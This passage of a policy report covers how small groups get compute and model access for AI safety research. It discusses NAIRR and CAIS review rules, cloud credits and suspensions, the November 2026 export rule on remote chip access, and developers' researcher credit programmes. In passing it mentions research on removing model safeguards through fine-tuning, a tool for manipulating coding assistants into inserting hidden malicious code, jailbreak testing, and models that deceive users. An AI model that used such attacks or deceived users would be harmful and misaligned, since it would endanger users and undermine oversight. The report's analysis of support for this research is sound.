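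At least two peer reviewers assess each full proposal, in rounds held about once a month. The proposals they select go to a matching committee with a representative from every provider. This committee can change the machine or the amount of compute, so a group can lose most of its request without being rejected.

The membership of the matching committee matters for safety research because NAIRR's partners include Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models a group may be planning to attack. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask NAIRR to hide their proposal from the other partners. A group that needs credits for a company's model can't take that option, because the company has to know about the project to supply the credits.

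Successful applicants hear within three months and then spend one to three weeks getting set up with the provider. Argonne's page on the call that opened in May 2024 gives a faster schedule, with decisions by the end of the month on requests submitted by the 15th. Each provider also has its own eligibility rules. NAIRR doesn't generally require US citizenship, but access to a few machines does, so having a foreign doctoral student on the team could limit where the project runs.

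The group then has twelve months to use its time. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for the university's researchers, the group sends short updates after one month and six months and a three-page report at the end. It can apply for more time through a process much like the original application. Neither set of slides mentions cutting an allocation because of unused hours.

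### Safety as a reason to grant compute

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals prioritised safety over other subjects, such as healthcare and the environment. Its instructions emphasise "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", and their examples of suitable work include testing and evaluating AI systems, making models easier to interpret, reducing their vulnerability to adversarial attacks, and finding ways to assure that a model obeys safety guarantees. The call stayed open until 1 March 2024 (Dillon, 2024), and projects were meant to finish within six months.

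A study of how fine-tuning removes safeguards would have suited this call very well and earned the group points for alignment with its theme, though the same project description might trigger a subject flag at a commercial provider.

Safety has since become one priority among many. The call that opened in May 2024 had thirteen focus areas, one of which covered AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. Others included cancer treatment and manufacturing. The list Dahan and colleagues presented in January 2026 has six. The first combines AI methods for scientific discovery with improvements in "AI interpretability, security and trust", and the word "safety" no longer appears. The group could still apply under that heading but would compete with projects that use AI to study proteins or materials.

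Companies direct their NAIRR contributions to particular research topics. NSF lists OpenAI as contributing up to $1 million in model credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Anthropic offered access to its Claude model for ten researchers working on climate change. Even with a strong proposal, a safety group might therefore find credits for one company's model but not another's. NAIRR's catalogue also changes as donors come and go. In January 2026 it listed the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause".

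### Checks for dangerous work

None of the six review criteria concerns misuse. The first call's instructions include no question about whether a project is dual-use, and the steps Dahan and colleagues describe don't include a review of dangerous capabilities. An individual provider may still ask such questions when setting up an account, and a reviewer may raise a worry unprompted.

Applicants come closest to answering a question about danger when they declare restrictions on the project's materials. They must list export-controlled code, anything covered by US arms-export rules, proprietary datasets and personal health information. They also list every team member, with citizenship where a federal facility requires it. NAIRR can tell from these declarations which machines can lawfully hold the code and data and who may log in, but they have little bearing on whether the finished work could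 hurt anyone. The fine-tuning group might have nothing to declare because it uses an open-weight model and public data, while a team working on a harmless simulation could have a lot to declare if a defence contractor wrote its software.

According to the NAIRR Pilot's description of its governance, a steering committee with members from each federal agency that contributes resources oversees the programme. Below it, a programme office staffed by federal agencies sets allocation policy, and an allocations working group runs the review. Peer reviewers and the matching committee handle individual proposals. None of these bodies is specifically responsible for dual-use research. If a reviewer thought a project was too dangerous, the published procedure doesn't show who would make the final decision or how the applicant could appeal.

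At least some research with obvious dual-use potential has passed screening. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a University of Louisiana at Lafayette project that built a tool called MalInstructCoder to test whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output still looked normal. The team found that such attacks were possible. NSF presents the project as a success, which suggests that officials were comfortable with it. The same page features a facility at Northeastern University that lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models.

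These examples show that NAIRR has supported attack research, but NSF chose them for publicity. They don't show how reviewers would treat a study of pathogens, which could do more harm and makes the public far more nervous.

NAIRR's openness rules cause a different difficulty for dangerous-capability research. NAIRR posts the lead researcher's name and institution and the project's title and abstract on its website, and it requires project results to be open and publishable. The fine-tuning group's results would include a working model with its safeguards removed. Releasing that model would help other researchers check the findings, but it would also make the model available to anyone who wanted to misuse it. Columbia's guide says groups should make all project products public "to the extent possible", which may allow the group to publish the findings and hold back the model. The people running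 a scheme that screened for danger would probably want such a group to withhold more.

Openness also discourages some start-ups. Applicants to the first call were told to leave proprietary information out of their proposals, because staff from several sites would read them. Researchers who expected to produce commercial intellectual property had to make separate arrangements with the computing providers. The two-person company building a tool to find security flaws would meet this obstacle, and probably the federal-grant requirement too, before anyone assessed how criminals might use the tool.

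### NAIRR since September 2026

On 1 September 2026, NSF announced a NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. The center will coordinate the providers, run the national portal, support and train users, and gather suggestions from researchers. It will also move "appropriate functions" of the pilot into a long-term service.

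The $35 million award is spread over five years. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), it pays for organisation, services and coordination. The funding should make NAIRR easier to use, but it does little by itself to relieve a shortage of chips.

NSF's announcement doesn't mention dual-use review or any change to the criteria for research proposals. That could change later, because NSF's call for bids made the center responsible for NAIRR's operating framework and measures of success, within requirements that NSF and other federal agencies set. The center could add a risk question to the new portal if the agencies wanted one. It could also record why each request failed.

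NAIRR's legal position is still provisional. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill this year to establish it in law, but MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reported in September that NAIRR had no permanent status. NSF's *Super Intelligence* page, which NSF renamed after an executive order of 29 September, still lists NAIRR as a pilot.

### Public schemes in other countries

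Governments elsewhere provide compute in different ways, which affects who can screen a project. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, mapped these schemes for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, using interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. They class the UK's AI Research Resource, like NAIRR, as public infrastructure designed for AI, and consider this approach effective for supporting AI research, including safety research. They class EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership behind the AI Factories, as a general-purpose provider that is taking on new AI priorities. India's national AI programme includes vouchers that help users buy compute from commercial suppliers.

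A public body that owns the machine can approve a project and run it under a single set of rules. Under a voucher scheme, a group needs the government to approve the money and a company to approve the account. The company could suspend the fine-tuning group's work even after the group had won its voucher. A similar problem can arise within NAIRR when the matching committee sends a project to a commercial cloud.

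Davies and Vipra also recommend that governments explore attaching conditions to the use of public compute. They list this among ways to avoid "value capture", in which private companies take most of the benefit of public spending. Such conditions, like NAIRR's rule on open results, concern who gains from the work. A government could also require safety precautions as a condition of use, but that would serve a different aim.

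Schemes of the same type in this classification can differ in their ethics questions, nationality checks, decision times and appeals, so the lack of a question about danger in NAIRR's criteria isn't evidence about what the UK, EuroHPC or India asks applicants.

### The Center for AI Safety cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, lends its computing cluster only to safety researchers. Its published rules limit users to machine-learning safety projects that its staff have approved in advance, and anyone who uses the cluster for something else faces temporary or permanent suspension. CAIS says it is "particularly excited" to support work on how well language models resist attacks, which a commercial provider might flag because it involves attacking AI models.

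CAIS sets no limit on the GPUs or GPU-hours that approved groups can use for a full project. The lead researcher can add four collaborators without asking, and they receive the same priority in the queue. Access normally runs until one of three yearly review points, which fall just after major conference deadlines, and groups can ask for one or two four-month periods at a time. People on training programmes and other early-career researchers usually get access to only part of the cluster.

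Because researchers share the CAIS cluster, a single job can run for at most 48 hours unless staff approve a longer one, and the scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs. Before conference deadlines, researchers may be unable to reserve any GPUs. When a group asks for an extension, CAIS considers the new proposal and what the group has produced on the cluster.

CAIS's rules differ from NAIRR's most on what counts as safety. CAIS excludes work that improves general capabilities, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks or the ability to reason. It also excludes work that makes models safer only by making them more capable. For example, improving a medical model's accuracy might reduce harmful answers, but the work would be ineligible if the improvement came from general skill.

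This exclusion is reasonable because almost any improvement to an AI model can be presented as a safety improvement. A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually do less accidental harm. Without the exclusion, a cluster meant for neglected safety problems could fill up with work that companies already have strong incentives to do. CAIS also owns the cluster and is free to choose who uses it, and a group it turns down loses only this source of compute.

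The rule is hardest to apply to research that advances both safety and capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it less likely to ignore a ban on answering dangerous requests, and also more useful to a business. A study of a model's internals might explain why it deceives users and also reveal how to make it run faster. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether either project mainly contributes to safety.

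CAIS will consider research outside its usual topics if applicants can justify the work's effect on safety, but they may not know at the start what the work will lead to. Researchers with an established record in AI safety probably find this easier, because they know the arguments and can point to earlier papers. A start-up or a university group from another field could describe an equally good idea in terms that sound like ordinary capability research. The published rules leave the decision to CAIS staff and describe no appeal process.

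The threat of suspension may also affect a project after approval. If a group studying adversarial attacks notices that its training method makes the model better at mathematics, the scientifically interesting next step is to find out why. Under CAIS's rules, that could count as a new project outside the approved direction. A careful group would ask CAIS first, but a nervous one might not pursue the question at all. CAIS could avoid much of this by discussing brief detours with groups, and its staff may well do so, but the written rules mention only suspension.

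CAIS's rules and NAIRR's criteria would sort the same proposals quite differently.

| | NAIRR | CAIS cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Main test of subject | Has an AI component and fits the focus areas | Focuses on machine-learning safety |
| Question about dangerous uses | None in the published criteria | None in the published rules |
| Capability research | Eligible | Excluded |
| Who decides | Peer reviewers, then a committee of providers | CAIS staff |
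| Published time to decision | Two weeks for a small request, up to three months for a full one | None given |
| Published appeal route | None in the described process | None in the rules |

Neither scheme's subject criteria measure how dangerous a project is. A harmless project that makes a model better at arithmetic could run on NAIRR but not on the CAIS cluster. A virology team testing whether chatbots give hazardous laboratory advice might be accepted on both, although its subject looks far more alarming.

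### Awards without refusals

NAIRR had supported more than 400 research teams when NSF invited bids for the Operations Center in September 2025, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. NSF counted more than 600 teams in its two-year review and more than 800 research projects in September 2026. Bruch's figure of about 900 also includes educators. These totals use slightly different units, but the programme has clearly grown quickly.

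None of these announcements gives the number of applications or refusals, so they don't show the success rate. Those 800 awards would mean an 80% success rate if 1,000 groups applied, but only 20% if 4,000 did. The totals also include groups that got a tenth of what they asked for alongside groups that got all of it, without distinguishing between them.

Scarcity could explain many refusals and cuts. The federally supported machines in NAIRR's January 2026 catalogue include about 1,360 H100-class chips. If they ran every hour of the year, they would supply nearly 12 million GPU-hours, enough for fewer than 240 requests the size of the 50,000-hour example. NAIRR can't allocate all of that time, because NSF's ACCESS programme allocates some of the same resources.

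Researchers could use the titles and abstracts in NAIRR's public list of awards to count how many projects test dangerous abilities or build attacks. A low count might mean that reviewers reject such projects, that few groups propose them, or that applicants describe them in milder language. The list leaves out rejected applications, so it can't show which explanation is right.

The CAIS rules contain no figures for applications, approvals or suspensions. Groups that use the cluster must let CAIS feature them or their papers on its website, so some of the supported work should be public. The groups that CAIS turned away would reveal the most about the boundary of safety research.

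## Cloud credits, identity checks and size thresholds

A small group without time on a public or donated machine can still rent chips from a commercial cloud provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three largest providers, give some start-ups and researchers cloud credits. The provider's terms of use determine what a group may do with the credits. US export rules add checks on where customers come from and who owns them, and a rule issued in November 2026 extends those checks to compute rented outside the United States.

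### What a credit buys

In 2025, the highest standard offers of cloud credits to start-ups were about $100,000 from Amazon's Activate programme, $150,000 from Microsoft for Startups, and $350,000 over two years from Google for AI companies. To get the largest sums, a company generally had to be young and backed by an investor or accelerator that the provider recognised. Academics got much less. Google offered up to $5,000 to university staff and postdocs and up to $1,000 to doctoral students. Amazon capped student awards at $5,000, and Microsoft gave much of its academic support through themed calls for proposals. The companies change these amounts often.

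If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, $5,000 buys about 1,700 GPU-hours. The university group studying how fine-tuning removes safeguards wanted three times that from NAIRR. A $100,000 credit buys about 33,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight H100s continuously for nearly six months. That would probably be plenty for the two-person start-up that finds security flaws, if it could get the full amount without a recognised investor.

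Cloud credits don't guarantee access to GPUs. New accounts often start with a GPU quota at or near zero, and the customer has to ask the provider to raise it. The provider may refuse because it has no spare chips in that region or suspects fraud, since criminals open cloud accounts with stolen cards to mine cryptocurrency. Credits also expire, so a group that waits months for a quota can lose part of its award.

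### Forbidden uses and suspended accounts

The three providers' terms in 2025 let customers test the security of their own systems within published limits and banned attacks on anyone else's. The two-person start-up could therefore run its tool in a sealed test environment but would need the owners' permission to probe machines elsewhere. The providers set tighter limits on tests that flood a system with traffic, because they can disrupt other customers.

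The general bans on harmful content covered fraud, malicious software, child sexual abuse material and the promotion of violence. They were broad and contained little about research. Amazon's acceptable-use policy ran to about a page. A group that removes an open-weight model's safeguards on rented chips doesn't obviously break any of these terms, but no clause protects the work either. If the group fine-tunes a company's model through the provider's service, the rules for that model also apply.

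Amazon's customer agreement let the company suspend an account immediately on notice if the customer's use posed a security risk, could expose Amazon to liability or could be fraudulent. Google normally gave a customer 24 hours to correct a breach but could act at once in an emergency. Microsoft promised notice unless it reasonably believed it had to suspend the account immediately. Each company reviewed its own suspension decisions. Google had an appeal form for suspended projects, while Amazon and Microsoft customers mainly went through support staff.

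Unlike a large customer, a doctoral student with a $1,000 credit probably has no account manager to call about a suspended account. There appear to be no public counts of how many research accounts providers suspend, how many they restore or how long restoring them takes.

### Depending on a provider

A start-up that accepts credits tends to build its software around the provider's storage, security tools and sometimes custom chips. When the credits run out, the company must either pay full price or spend engineering time moving its software elsewhere. It may also have to pay to transfer its data.

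The provider may also be a competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models. Amazon and Google also own parts of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. In 2024 Amazon began letting start-ups spend Activate credits on models from outside companies, including Anthropic. A start-up that sells an alternative to one of these models could therefore depend for its compute on a company that profits from its rival.

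In a January 2025 report, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, examined the biggest of these partnerships. They warned that the partnerships could make it harder for AI developers to switch providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. The report covered investments worth billions of dollars, so it is only indirect evidence about start-ups that use cloud credits. There is little public evidence that a provider has used a safety flag to hold back a competitor.

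How much a suspension harms a group depends largely on what the group builds. The fine-tuning group can copy its scripts and an open-weight model to another supplier in a few days. A start-up with paying customers and years of stored data can't move so easily, and it could lose contracts after even a short suspension.

### Proposals to check cloud customers

Banks must establish who their customers are and who ultimately owns them. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar duties for compute providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). A provider would verify the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of compute, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the US government. Officials would set the threshold with industry and keep adjusting it so that it covered the development of the most advanced models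 and as few other projects as possible.

Egan and Heim saw cloud controls as having an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud provider can limit a customer's compute and cut off access at any time, whereas a seller can't easily take back a chip. Their scheme would also exempt small groups if officials kept the threshold near the frontier. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 hours on an A100 come to about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly 1/4,500 of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk.

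In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, however small the account. Providers would also have had to report those who trained large AI models with abilities useful for cyber-attacks. A doctoral student in Toronto renting one GPU for an afternoon would have faced the identity check but would not have been reported.

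On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department control foreign adversaries' remote use of restricted technology, including AI chips in the cloud. By 18 November the department had issued its own rule, but the bill had not become law, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

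### The November 2026 rule

The rule makes a large exception to a long-standing position. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that they did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best American chips could apparently rent them abroad instead. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

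BIS (2026) announced on 15 November that it was closing this route. Its interim final rule took effect on 19 November and applies while the agency collects public comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know that the hardware is going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the rule by choosing not to check. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)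 lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

A data centre's operator may also need a licence. If it starts supplying restricted companies above the threshold after the chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. WilmerHale adds that this applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, and that American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

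The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States because, as the National Law Review points out, their chips have never left the country and so haven't been exported. The rule therefore doesn't stop a Chinese-owned start-up from renting chips in Virginia, although a provider may refuse for its own reasons.

The rule also covers indirect use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a BIS explanation that extends the rule to customers based elsewhere who train models for a restricted company, help to train them, or supply it with models. A European start-up with a large Chinese client could count towards the threshold even if all its owners were European.

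The only exception based on purpose covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, and it requires a report to BIS. Systems that generate new text, images or software don't qualify. Katten describes no comparable exception for safety research.

### How much compute 12 million TPP is

An H100 scores about 15,800 TPP, so about 750 of them reach the threshold. The National Law Review uses a score of 15,832 and gets 758 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. The table applies that score to machines of the sizes academics and small companies use, and assumes about 5,000 TPP for an A100.

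| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Four A100s, the typical academic's share | 20,000 | 0.2% |
| One server with eight H100s | 127,000 | 1.1% |
| The Austrian academic cluster, counting all 26 accelerators as H200s | 412,000 | 3.4% |
| A job on 64 H100s | 1.01 million | 8.4% |
| 758 H100s | 12 million | 100% |
| NAIRR's 1,360 H100-class chips | 21.5 million | 179% |

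Together, NAIRR's machines exceed the threshold, but they are in the United States and serve American institutions. For data centres abroad, the threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can access. A European cluster with thousands of H100s can stay below it if those companies have access to only a few hundred.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a customer can use, not how long it can use them. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would take almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations. The US threshold is therefore lower in practice than the EU's, since a restricted company could exceed it without training a model that the EU would presume to pose a systemic risk.

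It is also lower than the limit for an exemption that BIS created in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips but allowed small orders without a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per recipient each year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally withdraws it.

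BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres", so splitting the work between buildings doesn't avoid the threshold. Data centres are linked if they share resources and workloads as a single system, whether the connection is physical or digital. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest.

The law firms are less clear about whether different customers' compute should be added together. Holland & Knight describes the threshold as applying to compute for restricted "companies", while Katten writes of "a" restricted company and recommends tracking the total for each customer group. If all restricted customers count together, a provider close to the limit might have to turn away a Chinese-owned start-up that wanted only eight chips, which would never reach the limit on their own if each corporate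 group were counted separately.

### The checks on data centres

BIS now expects chip sellers to obtain information about a foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the result as layered checks, because the seller checks the data centre and the data centre checks its users.

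Even when no licence is needed, the seller must tell the buyer that a later switch to restricted use would require one. Katten recommends that data centres go further by screening their customers' owners, asking what customers will use the chips for, including model training, and tracking each customer group's total. It also suggests contracts that ban restricted use and resale and let the data centre audit, suspend or terminate an account.

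A small group could easily encounter these terms in an ordinary rental contract. A contract that asks about model training will require the fine-tuning group to describe its work, even though BIS's threshold has nothing to do with safeguards. The provider could then flag the work because of its subject, based on a form it introduced for export compliance.

An older control may matter more to small data centres. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country if the chips are "for" a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. BIS guidance from May 2026 confirmed that the rule covers these companies' subsidiaries in other countries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). BIS now maintains that chips have always counted as "for" a restricted company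 if it has remote use of more than half of a data centre's total compute.

The law firms mention no minimum size for this 50% test. Suppose a small German provider imports 24 H100s so that a Chinese-owned start-up can rent 16 of them. The start-up would use about 2% of the 12-million threshold but two-thirds of the provider's capacity. On BIS's reading, the exporter needed a licence. A very large provider could rent out the same 16 chips without coming near either limit, so small providers have more reason than large ones to avoid such customers.

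BIS's legal position is open to challenge. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about past deployments "contestable", and WilmerHale questions whether the agency has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS itself had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Still, BIS is urging companies that broke the older control to report themselves, and few data centre operators will want to challenge its position in court over a customer with two servers.

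### Chips going to five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to, or move them within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion to restricted users especially high. The requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips, and BIS can add countries. BIS decides each application individually, considering national security, the country's own export controls and its cooperation with American officials.

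No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided the supplier reports to BIS every month. According to the National Law Review (2026), these reports must identify everyone involved and their ultimate parents, and give the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American company's laboratory in Singapore can therefore get chips more easily than a local university can.

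The five countries join several groups of countries already subject to licence requirements before the Diffusion Rule, which absorbed them into its worldwide system. Morrison Foerster explains that the new rule restores those earlier requirements. Holland & Knight also reports a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. Katten and Jones Day don't list the Emirates among the new destinations, possibly because it already belonged to one of the older groups.

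Small shipments don't appear to be exempt. BIS has removed the exception for small orders along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule, and the 12-million threshold applies only to the control on data centres. The National Law Review reports that several other exceptions, including one for chip manufacturing, remain available in some circumstances. Unless a purchase qualifies for one of those, even a single eight-chip server for a Malaysian university would need a licence.

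Universities also don't seem to have their own exemption. Katten, Jones Day and the National Law Review describe none, and the requirement for the five countries depends on the chip and the destination, regardless of the buyer. It is less clear whether the data-centre control covers a Chinese university that rents chips abroad, because most of the law firms write that it concerns "companies", while Jones Day writes "entities". A cautious provider will probably treat the university as restricted either way.

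### Which small groups the rule affects

The clearest direct effect is on small groups that buy advanced chips in the five countries, because they have to wait while the seller applies for a licence. If a computer-science department in Kuala Lumpur wants one H100 server for interpretability research, its grant could end before BIS decides on the application. The department could instead use older gaming cards such as the RTX 3090, because the controls don't cover chips that score below 4,800 TPP and aren't designed or marketed for data centres. Those cards may be good enough for work on an eight-billion-parameter model, but fine-tuning larger models on them would be slow or impossible.

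The rule can also directly affect small data-centre operators outside the United States if their main customers come from restricted countries. A start-up that rents out a few dozen chips has to know who owns its customers and how much of its capacity each one uses. Very few university clusters would be in this position, because their users are mostly their own staff and students.

The rule may affect a larger number of groups only indirectly, through their providers. A start-up in Berlin with a Hong Kong investor and eight rented H100s uses about 1% of the threshold, so it doesn't need a licence on that ground. Its provider still has to find out how much control the investor has, keep the evidence and perhaps pass information to a chip seller. If the account brings in a few thousand dollars a month, a few hours of legal work could use up the profit, and the provider may decline it, as banks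 with similar duties have sometimes done with small customers. Providers could also be reluctant to accept academic projects with Chinese partners, even when nobody involved comes near the threshold.

The Association of American Universities (AAU) predicted this kind of reaction to a different export rule, the Affiliates Rule, which would extend restrictions on listed organisations to their affiliates. It warned that universities would "likely adopt overly conservative compliance approaches" because BIS hadn't defined adequate due diligence. AAU was arguing for its members, and the Affiliates Rule has been suspended for most of its existence. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. The November rule does at least list some of the information BIS expects, which may leave less room for excessive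 caution.

Even groups with no foreign connections could pay more if providers spread the cost of these checks across all their customers. The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured an effect on prices or refusals.

The rule should have little effect on most other small groups. An American university that wants to fine-tune away a model's safeguards can use its own cluster, NAIRR or an American cloud region without falling under the rule. A British or Canadian university can still buy an H100 server for its own researchers without a licence under the new controls. A Thai university may have to wait for a licence even for a harmless study of rice yields, though the rule doesn't restrict a French criminal who rents one GPU to write phishing emails. Universities in the five countries have until 19 January 2027 to ask BIS for a new exemption for small orders.

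## Model credits and vetted access to restricted models

Small groups that study a closed model depend on its developer for access. Large developers give away some access as model credits, and some of them let approved users work with fewer blocks. The developer, and sometimes the US government, can end these arrangements.

### Why a model can be worth more than a machine

In spring 2022, while US officials were still designing NAIRR, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, urged them to offer researchers access to trained models as well as compute and data. Their argument, in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, rests largely on how much less it costs to study a model than to train one.

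GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million to train, but studying it can cost far less. A paper on the model's bias against Muslims probably used fewer than 10,000 prompts, with about 20 tokens in each prompt and a similar number in each answer. At the 2022 price of $0.06 per thousand tokens, 10,000 prompts and their answers would cost about $24, which Anderljung and colleagues rounded up to $100. They calculated that giving $500 in credits to each of the roughly 19,000 AI doctoral students in the United States would cost $9.5 million, roughly the cost of training one model the size of DeepMind's Gopher.

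Queries have become cheaper since then. One of NAIRR's example requests uses prices of $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the bias study would cost $4, and asking a model 10,000 questions, with 500 tokens in and 500 out each time, would cost $100.

Compute is also a poor substitute for access to the model itself. Even if a university could train its own rival to GPT-3, it would not be studying the OpenAI model that the public uses. Anderljung and colleagues expected this problem to grow because companies would keep their best models private to make money from them and to prevent misuse. They also thought academics were well suited to scrutinising those models, since many care more about understanding a system than about selling it.

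Anderljung and colleagues proposed a NAIRR platform where researchers could query models hosted by the programme or by companies, and pay from their compute budgets. Researchers would get easy access to most models but would have to apply for those with high potential for misuse, and NAIRR would monitor for suspicious activity. They expected persuading companies to take part to be the hardest step. NAIRR now offers model credits from some companies, on each company's own terms.

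The argument fails for research that requires training a model. A group that wants to know whether removing virus data from the training set makes a model safer can't find out by querying a model that someone else has trained. Some companies let customers fine-tune models through their interfaces, which covers part of this work, but the companies choose which models and methods are available.

Access through a company's interface also fails for much interpretability research, because the interface normally returns only text. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that companies could let outsiders analyse a model's inner workings remotely without handing over its parameters. The credit programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic don't advertise this kind of access, so interpretability groups still depend mostly on open-weight models.

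### Credits for outside safety researchers

OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits for research on responsible deployment, risk and social effects. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be actively affiliated with a university or other research organisation, or belong to a non-profit that does research. OpenAI checks that the proposal fits its priorities and that the applicant and institution are real. It says it especially wants to help people with few resources, but researchers without an institution can't apply.

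OpenAI reviews applications four times a year, and successful applicants usually wait four to six weeks after that for their credits. A group that just misses the March review might start work in late July. The credits expire after a year, and a researcher who changes university has to apply again.

Anthropic reviews applications for its safety and alignment credits on the first Monday of each month. Successful applicants normally get $1,000 as well. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) lists no requirement to belong to an institution, but applicants must live where Claude is available. The company sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and doesn't reply to those it rejects, so rejected applicants can't tell whether the topic was too risky, the proposal was weak or the money had run out.

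A thousand dollars would pay for running the ten-thousand-question test ten times. It would pay for far fewer tests in which a model works through a long task. If a model reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 in each attempt to break into a practice network, one attempt costs $11.50 at the same prices, and trying fifty tasks five times each costs $2,875.

Neither company lifts its blocks for people who receive these credits. OpenAI lists misuse and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) among the topics it wants to fund, but says its usage policies still apply. It invites researchers who think it has suspended them in error to appeal. Anthropic warns that it will act against any organisation whose prompts violate its policies at a rate above its limits.

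A limit on the rate of violations disadvantages small groups that specialise in attacking models. If a safety team sends 2,000 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards) among 2,500 requests, its violation rate could be as high as 80%. A large company whose staff send the same number among a million ordinary requests would have a rate of 0.2%. Anthropic also advises research programmes with many members to share one account, so one member's red-teaming could lead to action against everyone.

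Anthropic offers two ways around this. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process, and Anthropic labels their account if it approves the request. This favours people with contacts at the company. Others can apply to a bug bounty programme that pays people for finding jailbreaks, which suits a search for new jailbreaks better than, say, a study of how often old ones still work.

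Thinking Machines Lab offers much larger grants for the work that these credits don't cover. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* describes grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training open-weight models. The program is a close match for the university group studying how fine-tuning removes safeguards, because the suggested topics include attacks that do this, training that resists such attacks, and narrow fine-tuning that unexpectedly makes a model misbehave in other ways.

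Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* required only a one-page summary, CVs and contact details, plus organisational details where applicable. The company promised to review proposals within a week of the 25 September deadline and offers up to six months of support. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) exclude most government employees and anyone on a US restricted-party list or in an embargoed country, but not independent researchers. Universities can't charge overhead to the grant, so academics whose institutions insist on it have to cover it from other funds or decline the grant.

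The publication terms are more restrictive. Grant holders must release whatever they publish under an open licence, and they need written approval from Thinking Machines Lab before publishing anything that uses its materials or mentions the company. The approval requirement probably covers almost every paper from a project run on Tinker. The company has also released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and a grant holder that found their safeguards easy to remove would need its approval to publish. The terms set no deadline for a decision and no limit on the grounds for refusal. A university can avoid these terms by negotiating a separate agreement, which would override them.

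The terms encourage publication but don't require it, so the fine-tuning group could describe its results without releasing the unsafe model. OpenAI asks applicants to read its sharing and publication policy before applying, and Anthropic's safety credits page lists no publication conditions.

Anthropic's separate science credits come with different conditions. The rules of its AI for Science programme require a biosecurity assessment of every application and require researchers to let Anthropic train models on everything they send and receive (Anthropic, 2026). A virology team would have to decide whether to share its most hazardous questions on those terms.

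### Vetted access in biology

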